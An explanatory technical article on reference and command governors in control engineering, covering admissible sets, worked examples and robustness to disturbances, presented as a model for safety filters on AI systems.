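# Safety governors: limiting the commands given to AI systems so that their outputs stay within safe bounds

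## What is a safety governor, and what does it assume?

A safety governor is a component, now almost always software, that sits between a system and whoever gives it commands. It predicts how the system would respond to each command. If the predicted response stays within the system's limits, the governor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes another command, as close to the original as the limits allow. The idea comes from control engineering, the discipline of making machines follow instructions by measuring what they do and correcting it, where it is called a reference governor or command governor. Kolmanovsky and Li, in *Protecting Systems from Violating Constraints Using Reference Governors*, call it an add-on. It is added to a controller that already works and does not change that controller.

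Governors belong to a wider family called safety filters. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when they could end in catastrophic failure. This approach is attractive for AI because the protection need not depend on where a command came from. In *Fast Reference Governors for Systems with State and Control Constraints*, Gilbert and Kolmanovsky (1999) proved that their governors keep a system within its limits for every possible sequence of commands. The proof therefore holds whether the commands come from a pilot, a route planner or a neural network that nobody fully understands.

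### The loop and its parts

In a car with cruise control, the driver sets a speed, which is the command, *r*, also called the reference or set-point. The cruise control is the controller, which compares the car's actual speed with the command and adjusts the throttle and brakes. The throttle or brake setting at any instant is the action, *u*. Hills and gusts of wind are disturbances, *w*, meaning influences on the car that nobody commanded. The state, *x*, is the set of variables, chiefly position and speed, that together with future inputs determine what the car does next.

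An output, *y*, is a quantity that someone needs to monitor, such as the gap to the lorry ahead. An output constraint is a limit that the output must satisfy at every moment, such as a minimum gap of ten metres. The driver's request goes to the governor first. If the driver requests 120 km/h with a slow lorry close ahead, the governor might pass on 95 km/h. This applied command, *v*, is the only command the cruise control receives. Kolmanovsky and Li reduce the design problem to finding a function that computes *v* from the request *r*, the system's state *x* and possibly the earlier applied commands.

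Checking the limits at the present moment is not enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it has broken no constraint, and yet no driver could save it. If the brakes can slow a car at a rate of at most *a*, a car with speed *s* at distance *d* from the wall can still stop only when

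$$s^2 \le 2ad.$$

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. The states that satisfy the inequality form an invariant set, meaning that a car that starts inside the set and brakes fully when it reaches the edge never leaves. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats keeping a system inside such a set as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable.

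Full braking is the car's fallback, a known safe manoeuvre that takes over when no other choice is safe. Hobbs and colleagues compare having a fallback to keeping a few weeks' salary in a savings account. A governor's usual fallback is simply to repeat the last command it passed on. It can do this because it only passes on commands that, according to the prediction, the system could follow indefinitely without breaking a limit.

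### How much work the limits can take

In an aircraft gas turbine, limits take up a large part of the control system. The pilot asks for thrust and the engine's computer adjusts the fuel. Too much fuel too quickly can overheat the engine or push a compressor into surge, a breakdown of the airflow through it. Too little, and the flame goes out. Kolmanovsky and Li list surge margins for the low-pressure and high-pressure compressors, limits on shaft speed and temperature, a limit against flame-out, a minimum idle setting for flight, and bounds on how far and how fast the actuators can move. (An actuator is the part that does the physical work, such as a valve or a control surface.)

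The control software has two parts, power management and limit protection. By one account, limit protection is in many ways the larger part, in both algorithms and code, although power management produces what the pilot asked for. The same kind of protection keeps trucks from rolling over, batteries from catching fire, and aircraft from breaking up in violent manoeuvres.

### Three places to intervene

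A safety filter can act on the command before the system receives it, on the action before it takes effect, or on the finished output.

In May 2016, an action filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved an F-16 over the Arizona desert, less than two years after the Air Force began fitting it. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system overrode the pilot's inputs at the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "run time assurance" only for devices of this kind, and treat governors as a related but separate architecture.

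A governor works one stage earlier than an action filter. It might reduce the angle at which the pilot asks the aircraft to meet the air, and leave the flight controller to achieve the reduced angle in its usual way. According to *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026), the main advantage is that this adds safety without interfering with stability, because the feedback between controller and machine is unchanged. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes to a certified flight controller are costly and hard to validate, while a filter on its commands can be added to an existing aircraft without redesigning or recertifying that controller. However, a governor depends on the controller working correctly. If the controller malfunctions, limiting its commands may achieve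 nothing, whereas an action filter acts on the controller's output. Many action filters rely on barrier functions, which restrict how fast the state may approach the edge of the safe set.

It is possible to intervene on a finished output only when somebody can hold it back. Nobody can withhold a temperature that a turbine has already reached. Text can still be withheld after it is generated, because most of the harm it can do comes later, when a person or a machine acts on it. *Human-AI Safety* imagines a conversation in which an AI's advice could lead to an accident with a microwave oven, and a safety filter changes the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. That sentence is the model's finished output, but it is also an action within the conversation, so the boundary between the second and third places blurs for language models.

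### Clipping, slowing and refusing

The most obvious device simpler than a governor is a clip, which blocks any request above a limit, such as an angle of 20 degrees. Autenrieb and colleagues explain that this fails because a clip doesn't account for how the system moves on its way to the new setting. A machine commanded to go to 20 degrees may well reach 23 before it settles.

The classical alternative is a low-pass filter, which smooths every command so that the system never receives a sudden jump. A simple one moves the applied command some fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the request at each time step. The most basic governor uses the same formula:

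$$v(t) = v(t-1) + \kappa(t)\,\bigl(r(t) - v(t-1)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \kappa(t) \le 1.$$

A governor sets κ at every step to the largest value that keeps the system safe, whereas a low-pass filter keeps κ constant. When κ is 1, the governor passes the command through unchanged.

Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, illustrate the difference between a governor and a fixed low-pass filter with an object that a controller pushes along a line. Neither the push nor the speed may exceed 0.1, in the units of the example. The controller's push is 0.917 times the remaining distance, less a term that damps the speed. From rest, a command to move 0.5 would require a push of 0.46, more than four times the limit. The governor can start with an applied command of about 0.11 and raise it as the object gets moving, which keeps the constrained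 quantities at their limits. A fixed filter can rarely do this. A command to move 0.1 needs a push of only 0.092, so the governor passes it unchanged. A filter slow enough for the large command would have delayed the small one as well.

The fixed filter can be a reasonable choice where sensors are poor and speed matters little, because it doesn't require measuring the state. Kolmanovsky and Li tested one on a system that becomes unstable after some large commands and whose output had to stay below 3.5. They chose a time constant of half a second by trial and error, and the filter kept the system stable and under the limit through the same commands that they gave the governor. It was slower than necessary, especially when the command stepped down. Because they tuned the filter by trial and error, its safety is not established for commands they didn't try.

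At the opposite extreme, a system can refuse a request, as an AI agent may. It then passes nothing on, and the operator has to guess what would have been acceptable. In the formula, this amounts to leaving κ at zero. A governor sometimes sets κ to zero too, but it repeats the test at the next step and moves the command toward the request as soon as the state permits. If the requested value would be unsafe however slowly the system approached it, the basic governor brings the applied command, in finite time, to the safe value nearest the request on the line between the command's starting point and the request. When the real machine behaves differently from the model, however, the governor may find no value it can certify. Garone and colleagues warn of "hang up", in which the governor holds an old command for a long time, which to the operator amounts to an unexplained refusal.

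### From saturating actuators to discrete time

The field began with the narrower problem of actuator saturation. An aircraft's control surfaces can only move so far, and when a controller commands more, they saturate, or stay at their limit. Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Stable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, describe two harmful effects. Many controllers add up past errors to eliminate them, and the sum keeps growing while an actuator is at its limit, which later produces a large overshoot. Saturation also distorts the balance between actuators. For example, if two actuators can each deliver at most 1, a command of 3 and 1.1 comes out as 1 and 1. The common remedy was to make the whole control system slower so that it seldom saturated, but this also slowed its response to small commands.

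Their solution was an "error governor" inside the loop, which scaled down the difference between the command and the measured response. They simulated it on a model of the F-8 aircraft. Four months later Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, moved the device outside the loop to act on the command, called it a Reference Governor, and tried it on a simulated AFTI-16, an experimental version of the F-16. They acknowledged that the governor needed measurements of the aircraft's full state and that, because it could alter only commands, a disturbance might still drive the actuators to their limits. They proposed reserving part of the actuators' range for disturbances, an early form of what engineers now call a margin.

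The early governors worked in continuous time, and computing which states were safe took far too long to do while the machine was running. Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan switched to discrete time, in which the system updates at regular ticks. According to Gilbert and Kolmanovsky, this cut the computing time on one of the earlier aircraft problems by several orders of magnitude. Gilbert, Kolmanovsky and Tan then built discrete-time reference governors in the mid-1990s. The first version multiplied the command by a number between 0 and 1. It could oscillate, and the interpolation formula above replaced it. In the same years, Alberto Bemporad and Edoardo Mosca developed a parallel line of governors using ideas from predictive control.

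### What has to be true beforehand

A governor's guarantee holds only if the system is already stable, meaning that it settles down when given a constant command. The machine itself can be unstable if its controller stabilizes it, as with the aircraft for which the second 1988 paper's method was meant. Stability for small commands can also be enough. In Kolmanovsky and Li's unstable example, a jump in the command from −4 to 2.56 sends the system out of control, but the governor raises the command gradually, which widens the range of starting states from which the system can recover. A governor cannot rescue a system whose controller can't hold it steady at any setting.

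A safety governor also assumes that the limits can be written down as a set *Y*, and the system's output *y* must belong to *Y* at every moment. A limit such as "the shaft never exceeds this speed" can be written this way, but "fly sensibly" must first be translated into quantities that a computer can check.

The third condition is a way to predict the system's response, or at least to bound it. Gilbert and Kolmanovsky assume a linear model of the system and a bounded set that contains every disturbance that can occur. They concede that planning for the worst disturbance in that set leads to more cautious designs than a statistical description would. Prediction also has to start from the present state, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, calls for fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues state that when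 a real system deviates significantly from its model, safety guarantees derived from the model are invalid.

Finally, when the governor starts, some command must exist that the system could follow indefinitely from its present state without breaking a limit. Once the governor has such a command, repeating it remains an option at every later step, a property known as recursive feasibility. Garone and colleagues note that the basic governor needs its designer to supply that first command, and the simplest way is to switch the governor on while the system is at rest. More elaborate governors can search for a safe first command themselves, but the search fails if none exists, as with the car two feet from the wall.

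## How does a governor decide how far to follow a command?

A governor tests a command by predicting what the system would do if the command never changed again. If every predicted output stays within its limits indefinitely, the governor can apply the command now. The prediction rarely comes true, because the governor usually changes the command a moment later. The test is meant to ensure that the governor can always fall back on repeating the last command.

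Engineers can carry out this test exactly for linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up and doubling an input doubles its effect. The theory of governors is most complete for these systems. Hardly any machine is perfectly linear, but many come close near their usual operating conditions.

### The admissible set

A linear system that updates at regular ticks has the form

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bv(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + Dv(t).$$

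Here *A* determines how the current state affects the next state, *B* determines how the applied command affects the next state, and *C* and *D* convert the state and command into the outputs that have limits. The model covers the machine and its controller together, so an output can be the controller's own action, and a limit on how hard an actuator may push works the same way as a limit on temperature. The combined system has to be stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of *A* has a magnitude below 1, so that the effect of any starting state dies away.

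Suppose the governor holds the command at *v*. The state approaches a resting value, $\bar x_v = (I-A)^{-1}Bv$, and the output approaches $\bar y_v = C\bar x_v + Dv$. Starting from state *x*, the output *j* steps later is

$$\hat y(j) = \bar y_v + CA^j(x - \bar x_v).$$

The first term is the final output. The second is the transient, the temporary part of the response, which shrinks towards zero as *j* grows. The admissible set contains every pair of command and state for which this output always stays in *Y*, the set of permitted outputs:

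$$O_\infty = \{(v,x) : \hat y(j) \in Y \ \text{for all } j = 0, 1, 2, \dots\}.$$

Whether a command is safe depends on both the command and the system's current state. A thrust setting that is harmless for an engine already running fast may be dangerous for the same engine at idle.

Each future step adds inequalities to the description of this set, and there are infinitely many future steps. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025), which applies a governor to equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, points out that no computer could finish calculating the exact set.

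To limit how many future steps it must check, a governor normally accepts only commands whose final output lies within slightly tightened limits, (1 − ε)*Y*, where ε is a small margin such as 0.01. With that margin, the output settles at least 1 percent inside the limit, so once the transient has fallen below 1 percent of the limit, the output can no longer reach the limit and later steps need no checking. If the transient starts at no more than twice the limit and shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, it is smaller than a 10 percent margin after 29 steps and a 1 percent margin after 51.

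According to Garone and colleagues, a finite list of inequalities is always enough when the system is stable, the set *Y* is bounded, and the outputs over several steps determine the whole state. The last two conditions limit the size of the transient, because a state that satisfies the first few inequalities cannot be arbitrarily far from rest. To find where the list ends, a designer adds the inequalities for one future step at a time. Linear programming, a standard method of optimizing under linear inequalities, gives the largest value that each new output could take while all the earlier inequalities hold. The list is complete when no new output can exceed its limit.

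A larger ε shortens the calculation but makes the governor more conservative, as *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) notes. *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2023) derives an upper bound on the number of steps to check, which grows as ε shrinks.

Gilbert and Kolmanovsky worked through the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base keeps upright. The motor current could not exceed 0.1 in scaled units. With a margin of 5 percent, the governor did not need to check any step after step 21. Steps 0 to 21 each contributed an upper and a lower limit, and the shrunken limits on the final output added two more, for a total of 46 inequalities. They then kept only every third step and tightened the remaining inequalities to compensate, which left 18. This cut each governor update from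 391 arithmetic operations to 153, and the pendulum responded almost as well.

The admissible set is also invariant while the command stays fixed. If the predicted outputs at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on are all within the limits, so are those from step 1 onward, which are exactly the outputs the governor would predict one step later for the same command. The margin does not affect this, because the final output depends only on the command.

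### The largest safe step

The basic governor, or scalar governor, uses the interpolation formula given earlier, which moves the applied command a fraction κ of the way from its last value to the request. It chooses the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the pair (*v*(*t*), *x*(*t*)) belongs to the admissible set, including the steady-state margin. When that set is a list of linear inequalities, $h_{x,i}^{\top}x + h_{v,i}^{\top}v \le s_i$, each one becomes an inequality in which κ is the only unknown. The solution is

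$$\kappa(t) = \min\left\{1,\ \min_i \frac{s_i - h_{x,i}^{\top}x(t) - h_{v,i}^{\top}v(t-1)}{h_{v,i}^{\top}\bigl(r(t) - v(t-1)\bigr)}\right\},$$

where the inner minimum covers only those inequalities whose denominator is positive. The numerator is the room that would remain under limit *i* if the governor repeated its last command. The denominator is the room that a full move to the request would use up. An inequality with a negative or zero denominator cannot get any tighter as the command moves, so the governor can ignore it.

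Evaluating this formula requires no search, and the work is proportional to the number of inequalities. If the admissible set is convex but has curved boundaries, the governor can find κ by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval and discarding half. Ten tests locate the answer to within a thousandth of the distance between the last command and the request.

If the last command was safe when the governor applied it, invariance ensures that it is still safe, so the governor can always keep it by setting κ = 0. A safe first command therefore guarantees a safe choice at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

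A simplified set, such as the pendulum's 18 inequalities, may not be invariant, so the test can occasionally fail even for κ = 0. The governor then repeats the last command. This is still safe, because when that command last passed the test, the prediction covered every future step.

The argument also applies to commands that vary over time. According to *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026), Bemporad and colleagues built a predictive command scheme in 1997 from a set of future command sequences that is closed under time shifts. After the first command in a sequence has taken effect, the remaining commands also form a permitted sequence, so they can serve as the plan for the next step.

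### A worked example

Consider a slider on a rail. Its controller pushes with a force equal to the distance between the command and the slider's position, *v* − *x*, and each unit of push moves it half a unit per step. The system is therefore

$$x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5v(t).$$

A push of more than 1 in either direction would damage the mechanism, so the limit is |*v* − *x*| ≤ 1. The slider starts with *x* = *v* = 0, and the operator requests *r* = 4.

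Under a constant command, the gap between command and position halves at every step. If the current push is within the limit, all later ones are too, so the admissible set reduces to the two inequalities *x* − 1 ≤ *v* ≤ *x* + 1. The steady-state margin has no effect here because the final push is always zero. At the start, the command can move one unit toward the request without exceeding the limit, but the request is four units away, so κ is 1/4.

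| Step | Position *x* | κ | Applied command *v* | Push *v* − *x* | Ungoverned position | Ungoverned push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.88 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.94 | 0.06 |

Without the governor, the first push is four times the limit and the second is twice the limit. With it, the push stays at the limit for seven steps. The value of κ dips after the first step because the slider starts with a full unit of room, but each later step frees only half a unit. The governed slider takes four more steps than the ungoverned one to reach position 3, and it stays four steps behind.

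The governor cuts back the request for 4 when the slider is at 0 but passes it unchanged when the slider is at 3. A fixed list of permitted commands could not do this, because it would have to either include 4 and allow the damaging first push, or exclude 4 and keep the slider from ever reaching a safe position. A low-pass filter with a constant κ would also do worse. To keep the push within the limit for this request, κ could be no higher than about 0.19, and the filter's command would still be only 3.09 at step 6.

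A governor is useful when exceeding the limit would do harm, or when saturation makes the whole system perform poorly. The slider would not need one if the limit of 1 were simply the most that its actuator could deliver, because the actuator would saturate and produce the same movement. Saturation does cause problems for the inverted pendulum. Gilbert and Kolmanovsky found that, without a governor, large commands made it unstable, or made it respond sluggishly and overshoot badly.

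### Two larger simulations

In the example from Garone and colleagues described earlier, the object that a controller pushes along a line is a double integrator, meaning that it accelerates in proportion to the push. *Reference and Command Governors* (Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano, 2014) gives a tutorial version of the same example. It reports that an ungoverned command to move 0.5 breaks the limits on both push and speed, with a speed of about 0.2 against a limit of 0.1. It describes the admissible set with 36 inequalities.

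The state here has two parts, position and speed, so the safe states for any one command form a two-dimensional region. This region shifts along the position axis as the command increases. Garone and colleagues plot the governed motion across the regions for commands of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. An object at rest at position 0 lies outside the regions for 0.25 and 0.5. As it picks up speed and moves, it enters the 0.25 region and then the 0.5 region, and the governor can raise the command each time. The applied command reaches 0.5 in finite time. With a top speed of 0.1, the object needs at least five seconds to cover a distance of 0.5.

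Kolmanovsky and Li simulated a spacecraft with a flexible appendage and a deliberately aggressive controller. When the spacecraft is at rest and receives a request to turn by one radian, the controller demands a turning moment of about 7.6, but the limit is 0.5. The appendage is also allowed to bend only slightly. The governor converted sudden steps in the request into gradual ramps and kept the orientation, bending and turning moment within their limits.

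### Reaching the request

A governor that never moved the command would be safe but useless, so the theory also has to show that the applied command gets to where the operator wants it. Suppose the governor starts with an admissible pair, the request stays constant from some moment on, and *Y* is convex, so a straight line between any two permitted outputs stays inside the set. If the final output for the request respects the shrunken limits, then *v* equals *r* after a finite number of steps. From then on, the governor passes the request through unchanged, and the system behaves as originally designed.

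Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, explain why *v* eventually reaches *r* under a more general governor. The governor can always keep its last command, so the distance between *v* and *r* never grows. That distance must therefore level off, and as it does, the changes in *v* become vanishingly small. With *v* nearly constant, the system settles close to the resting state for that command. The margin guarantees a zone of safe states, of at least some fixed size, around every resting state, and from inside that zone the governor can always take a step of a certain minimum size towards *r*. The changes in *v* can therefore become vanishingly small only if *v* reaches *r*.

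Gilbert and Kolmanovsky proved convergence for requests that eventually stay close enough to a constant value, but their proof puts no limit on how long it takes. For a request that keeps changing widely, the theory guarantees safety but not that the request will take full effect, though they remark that in practice the governor copes with much larger variations than the theorem allows. In their pendulum simulation, a request of 0.08 took full effect within 27 steps. A request of 0.2 never did, because the pendulum can hold constant commands only up to 0.1, and the governor's 5 percent margin lowers that limit to 0.095.

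A governor that can only move the command along the straight line to the request can get stuck when the set of permitted positions is not convex. For example, a pillar between a robot and its requested position makes the set non-convex, and the governor will stop the command at the pillar. Gilbert and Kolmanovsky mention this kind of trap, and *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026), which develops governors for non-convex constraints, notes that convergence results usually assume convex constraints.

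### Why the first rule oscillated

The interpolation formula replaced the "static" governor, which used the rule *v*(*t*) = κ(*t*)*r*(*t*). According to Garone and colleagues, at each step this governor chose the largest κ that kept the next state among those from which a command of zero would be safe.

For the slider, those are the positions between −1 and 1. If the rule must also respect the limit on the push, it applies commands of 1, then 1.5, then 1 from then on. The slider stays at 1, although it could safely sit at 4, because the rule requires it to be ready for a command of zero at any moment. The command rises and then falls, although the request has not changed, because the rule has no memory. Each movement of the system changes κ, which changes the command, which moves the system again. This amounts to a second feedback loop around the original one, and nobody has designed it to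 be stable.

The interpolation formula starts from the previous applied command. While the request stays constant, the applied command can only stay where it is or move closer to the request.

### Several commands at once

Many systems take more than one command, and a scalar governor applies the same κ to all of them. Suppose there are two sliders like the one above, both at rest at 0, with requests of 4 and 1. The first slider limits κ to 1/4, so the governor applies commands of 1 and 0.25, even though it could have safely applied the second slider's full request immediately.

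A vector governor gives each command its own κ and would apply 1 and 1. It chooses the values that minimize a weighted squared distance between the applied and requested commands. This is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints, and solving it normally takes an iterative solver. Gilbert and Kolmanovsky judged the vector version harder to implement and analyse.

Even a vector governor moves each command only between its last value and its own request. The command governor drops that restriction and chooses the closest safe combination:

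$$v(t) = \arg\min_v\ (v - r(t))^{\top} Q\,(v - r(t)) \quad \text{subject to } (v, x(t)) \in \tilde O_\infty,$$

where *Q* sets the relative importance of the commands and $\tilde O_\infty$ is the admissible set with its steady-state margin. Suppose two heaters share a supply of 10 kilowatts and are running at 2 and 8, and the operator requests 6 and 8. Leaving aside the transients, a scalar or vector governor stays at 2 and 8, because the second heater already has what it asked for and the first cannot have more. A command governor that weights the heaters equally moves to 4 and 6. Whether an operator would welcome this is another matter, since the second heater loses power that nobody asked it to give up. A larger weight on the second heater reduces the loss.

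If a sudden disturbance makes the last command unsafe, the command governor can sometimes recover by finding another, so engineers have used it in fault-tolerant systems. Garone and Kolmanovsky don't regard this as a clear advantage, because a command that jumps erratically after every small modelling error may be worse than one that stays constant briefly.

The main cost is computation. The quadratic program has few variables but often a great many inequalities, and the standard theory requires both an invariant set and an exact solution. Garone and Kolmanovsky found a way to relax both requirements. Their governor accepts an approximate solution *v′* if it is safe and if

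$$\|v' - r(t)\|_Q^2 \le \|v(t-1) - r(t)\|_Q^2 - \|v' - v(t-1)\|_Q^2,$$

where the double bars denote the weighted distance. Otherwise it repeats the last command. With two equally weighted commands, the condition means that *v′* must lie inside the circle whose diameter runs from the last command to the request. Any accepted move then makes progress in proportion to its size. They prove that constraint satisfaction and finite-time convergence survive, provided that the solver can make at least some minimum progress whenever the system is near rest.

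If the controller's computer is too weak to solve quadratic programs, an engineer can solve the problem in advance for every combination of state and request. The result is a table of regions, each with its own linear formula. The table can become very large, and it is valid only while the model and the limits stay the same.

The extended command governor relaxes the assumption that the command stays constant during the prediction. It predicts the effect of a constant part ρ plus a temporary part that decays to zero:

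$$\hat v(j) = \rho + C_\chi A_\chi^{\,j}\,\chi.$$

The designer fixes the matrices $A_\chi$ and $C_\chi$, which determine the shape of the decay. At each step the governor chooses ρ and the starting value χ, keeping ρ close to the request and χ small. A command that changes over time helps when, for example, an object is moving fast towards a barrier. To brake, the object may briefly need a command well behind it, and then one nearer to where it will stop. There may be no constant command that does both, and then only an extended governor has a safe option.

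According to Garone and colleagues, an extended governor responds faster, especially when actuators can change only at a limited rate, and allows the system to start from a wider range of states. They cite a study of vehicle rollover in which a scalar and an extended governor both kept the vehicle upright. The extended governor could recover from many more states but needed more computation. It can also jump to a quite different command when a scalar governor would keep its command unchanged.

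### Comparison with model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the main alternative to a governor for systems with limits. At each step, an MPC controller searches for the best sequence of actions over a number of future steps, subject to the limits. It applies the first action, then repeats the search with new measurements. MPC replaces the existing controller, whereas a governor is added to it.

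MPC has more freedom than a governor, because a governed system can only do what its existing controller would do in response to some sequence of commands. A governor therefore can't fix a poor controller. According to Kolmanovsky and Li, a governor is most attractive when an existing controller follows commands well but ignores limits, and demands for more agility or smaller hardware have begun to push the system against those limits. Engineers who know that controller are reluctant to replace it. Garone and colleagues give two more reasons to keep it. An MPC controller takes effort to compute and tune, and work has already gone into certifying the old one.

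Governors and MPC are mathematically close. Garone and colleagues describe a governor as an MPC controller that makes only one decision, the command, but checks its consequences over an almost infinite future. An extended command governor becomes a form of MPC if the temporary part of its command is a list of freely chosen values, one for each of the next few steps. The two also overlap in practice, because engineers often use MPC to choose the set-points of simpler controllers underneath. But governors have properties that are harder to obtain from MPC in general, such as a guarantee that a constant request takes full effect in finite time.

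Some designs combine a governor with model predictive control (MPC). In one machine for precision manufacturing, a fast stage with a short reach works together with a slow stage with a long reach, and the point being cut must always be within the fast stage's reach. The pattern to cut is fixed, so the governor controls only how quickly the machine follows it. It decides how many points of the pattern the machine should process in the next period, choosing fewer where the path is difficult. Garone and colleagues report that with this governor, an MPC controller that predicted only one step ahead met every limit on a pattern from a real design system.

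In *Reference Governor for Input-Constrained MPC to Enforce State Constraints* (2022), the MPC controller handles only the limits on its own actions, and the governor adjusts the set-point to enforce the limits on the state. This reduces computation because the optimization no longer has to include the state limits. The paper proves that the combined system is recursively feasible and that a constant set-point takes effect in finite time if the system could hold it safely.

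## How does the guarantee survive disturbances, measurement error and nonlinear behaviour?

The slider stayed within its limit because the governor's prediction was exact. Real machines are subject to gusts and friction that models leave out, their sensors are slightly wrong, and few are exactly linear. The guarantee can still hold if an engineer can bound the resulting error. The governor then predicts a range of possible outputs instead of a single one, and accepts a command only if the whole range stays within the limits.

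### Shrinking the limits

Suppose a disturbance *w* affects the system at every step:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bv(t) + B_w w(t), \qquad w(t) \in W.$$

Here *W* is the bounded set of possible disturbances. In a linear system, the effects of the disturbances simply add to the undisturbed prediction $\hat y(j)$. After *j* steps, the output can differ from that prediction by any element of the set

$$E_j = CB_wW \oplus CAB_wW \oplus \dots \oplus CA^{j-1}B_wW,$$

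where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. All the possible outputs are permitted exactly when $\hat y(j)$ lies in the smaller set

$$Y \sim E_j = \{\,y : y + e \in Y \ \text{for every } e \in E_j\,\}.$$

This operation is the Pontryagin difference, and engineers call its use here constraint tightening. If a temperature must stay below 900 degrees and disturbances could raise it by up to 15 degrees, the governor keeps its prediction below 885. For linear limits, as Garone and colleagues explain, the designer calculates the most that any element of $E_j$ could move the output towards each limit and subtracts that amount from the limit in advance. The governor then solves the same inequalities as before, with smaller numbers on the right-hand side.

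The sets $E_j$ grow with *j*, but they converge because the effect of old disturbances fades in a stable system. If the tightened limits leave some room, a finite list of inequalities still describes the admissible set, repeating the last command remains safe, and a constant request that meets the tightened limits still takes full effect in finite time.

If disturbances are too large, no command is admissible. Suppose a disturbance can move the slider by up to *d* at each step. A push of 1 falls to 0.5 at the next step, so if *d* is at most 0.5, the disturbance cannot raise the push above the limit, and the governor needs no extra safety margin. But a steady disturbance of more than 0.5 would hold the slider more than one unit from any constant command, so no command would be admissible. In most systems, the admissible set shrinks more gradually as disturbances grow, before it disappears.

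### When the state is uncertain

Now suppose the governor can measure the slider's position only to within 0.1. If its estimate is $\hat x$, the true push could be up to 0.1 larger than $|v - \hat x|$, so the limit on $|v - \hat x|$ becomes 0.9. If the estimates happen to be exact, the applied command rises through 0.9, 1.35, 1.8, 2.25, 2.7, 3.15 and 3.6, and reaches 4 on the eighth step instead of the seventh. The actual push never exceeds 0.9 in this case, because the governor leaves a tenth of the permitted push unused to allow for measurement error.

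A governor can narrow the uncertainty by tracking every state the system could be in. At each step, it uses the model to move this set forward, enlarges it to allow for disturbances, and removes any states inconsistent with the latest measurement. For example, suppose there are no disturbances, the slider is between 1.0 and 1.2, and the command is 2. The model predicts that the slider will be between 1.5 and 1.6 at the next step. If a sensor accurate to within 0.1 then reads 1.65, the slider must be between 1.55 and 1.75. Combining the two ranges puts it between 1.55 and 1.6, a much narrower range than the sensor gives alone.

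With several state variables, the shape of the exact set becomes more and more complicated, and the governor may have to recompute its admissible set while the machine is running. Garone and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation. It uses an observer, a running simulation of the system that measurements continually correct. The set of possible observer errors settles to a fixed size, so the designer can calculate the margin in advance, but the method is more conservative.

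A governor can work even without measurements. If disturbances move the slider by at most 0.05 per step, a simulation that starts within 0.1 of the slider's true position stays within 0.1 of it. This is because each step halves the existing error before adding at most 0.05. A governor without sensors can therefore use the same limit of 0.9 and also reach 4 in eight steps. This depends on the system being stable, and larger disturbances require a larger margin.

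Some of the uncertainty comes from the governor's own changes to the command. When a network delivers commands late, for example, the effect of the delay on the system is proportional to the size of the change. Unmeasured parts of a machine that respond quickly have a similar effect, since they depart from their resting values only when the command changes. In both cases, governors can keep the error within a chosen bound by limiting how much the command changes at each step. Kolmanovsky and Li describe a version that varies this limit over time, so that it can allow a larger change when earlier errors have died away.

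### Simulating a nonlinear system

The simple formula for the future output does not hold for a nonlinear system. Some engineers have used a linear model anyway, assuming that its current error would stay constant. Garone and colleagues report that this approach has been very useful in some applications, but it does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

The most direct alternative is to simulate the nonlinear model. The governor holds a candidate command constant in the simulation and rejects it if any output exceeds its limit. It tries the full request first and, if that fails, searches between the last command and the request. The simulation has to run long enough to ensure that no output can exceed its limit afterwards, and finding that length can be the hardest part of the design.

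Kolmanovsky and Li's unstable system, mentioned earlier, shows what this method can do. Its equation is

$$\dot x_1 = x_1^2 + u, \qquad -20 \le u \le 20,$$

where the dot means rate of change. The controller sets *u* according to the present error and the sum of past errors. If $x_1$ starts at −4 and the command jumps to 2.56, the controller calls for an action of about 30 and gets 20, so $x_1$ rises at an initial rate of 36 units per second. Above about 4.47, the squared term exceeds 20, and even full reverse action cannot stop the rise. In the model, $x_1$ then becomes infinite in a finite time.

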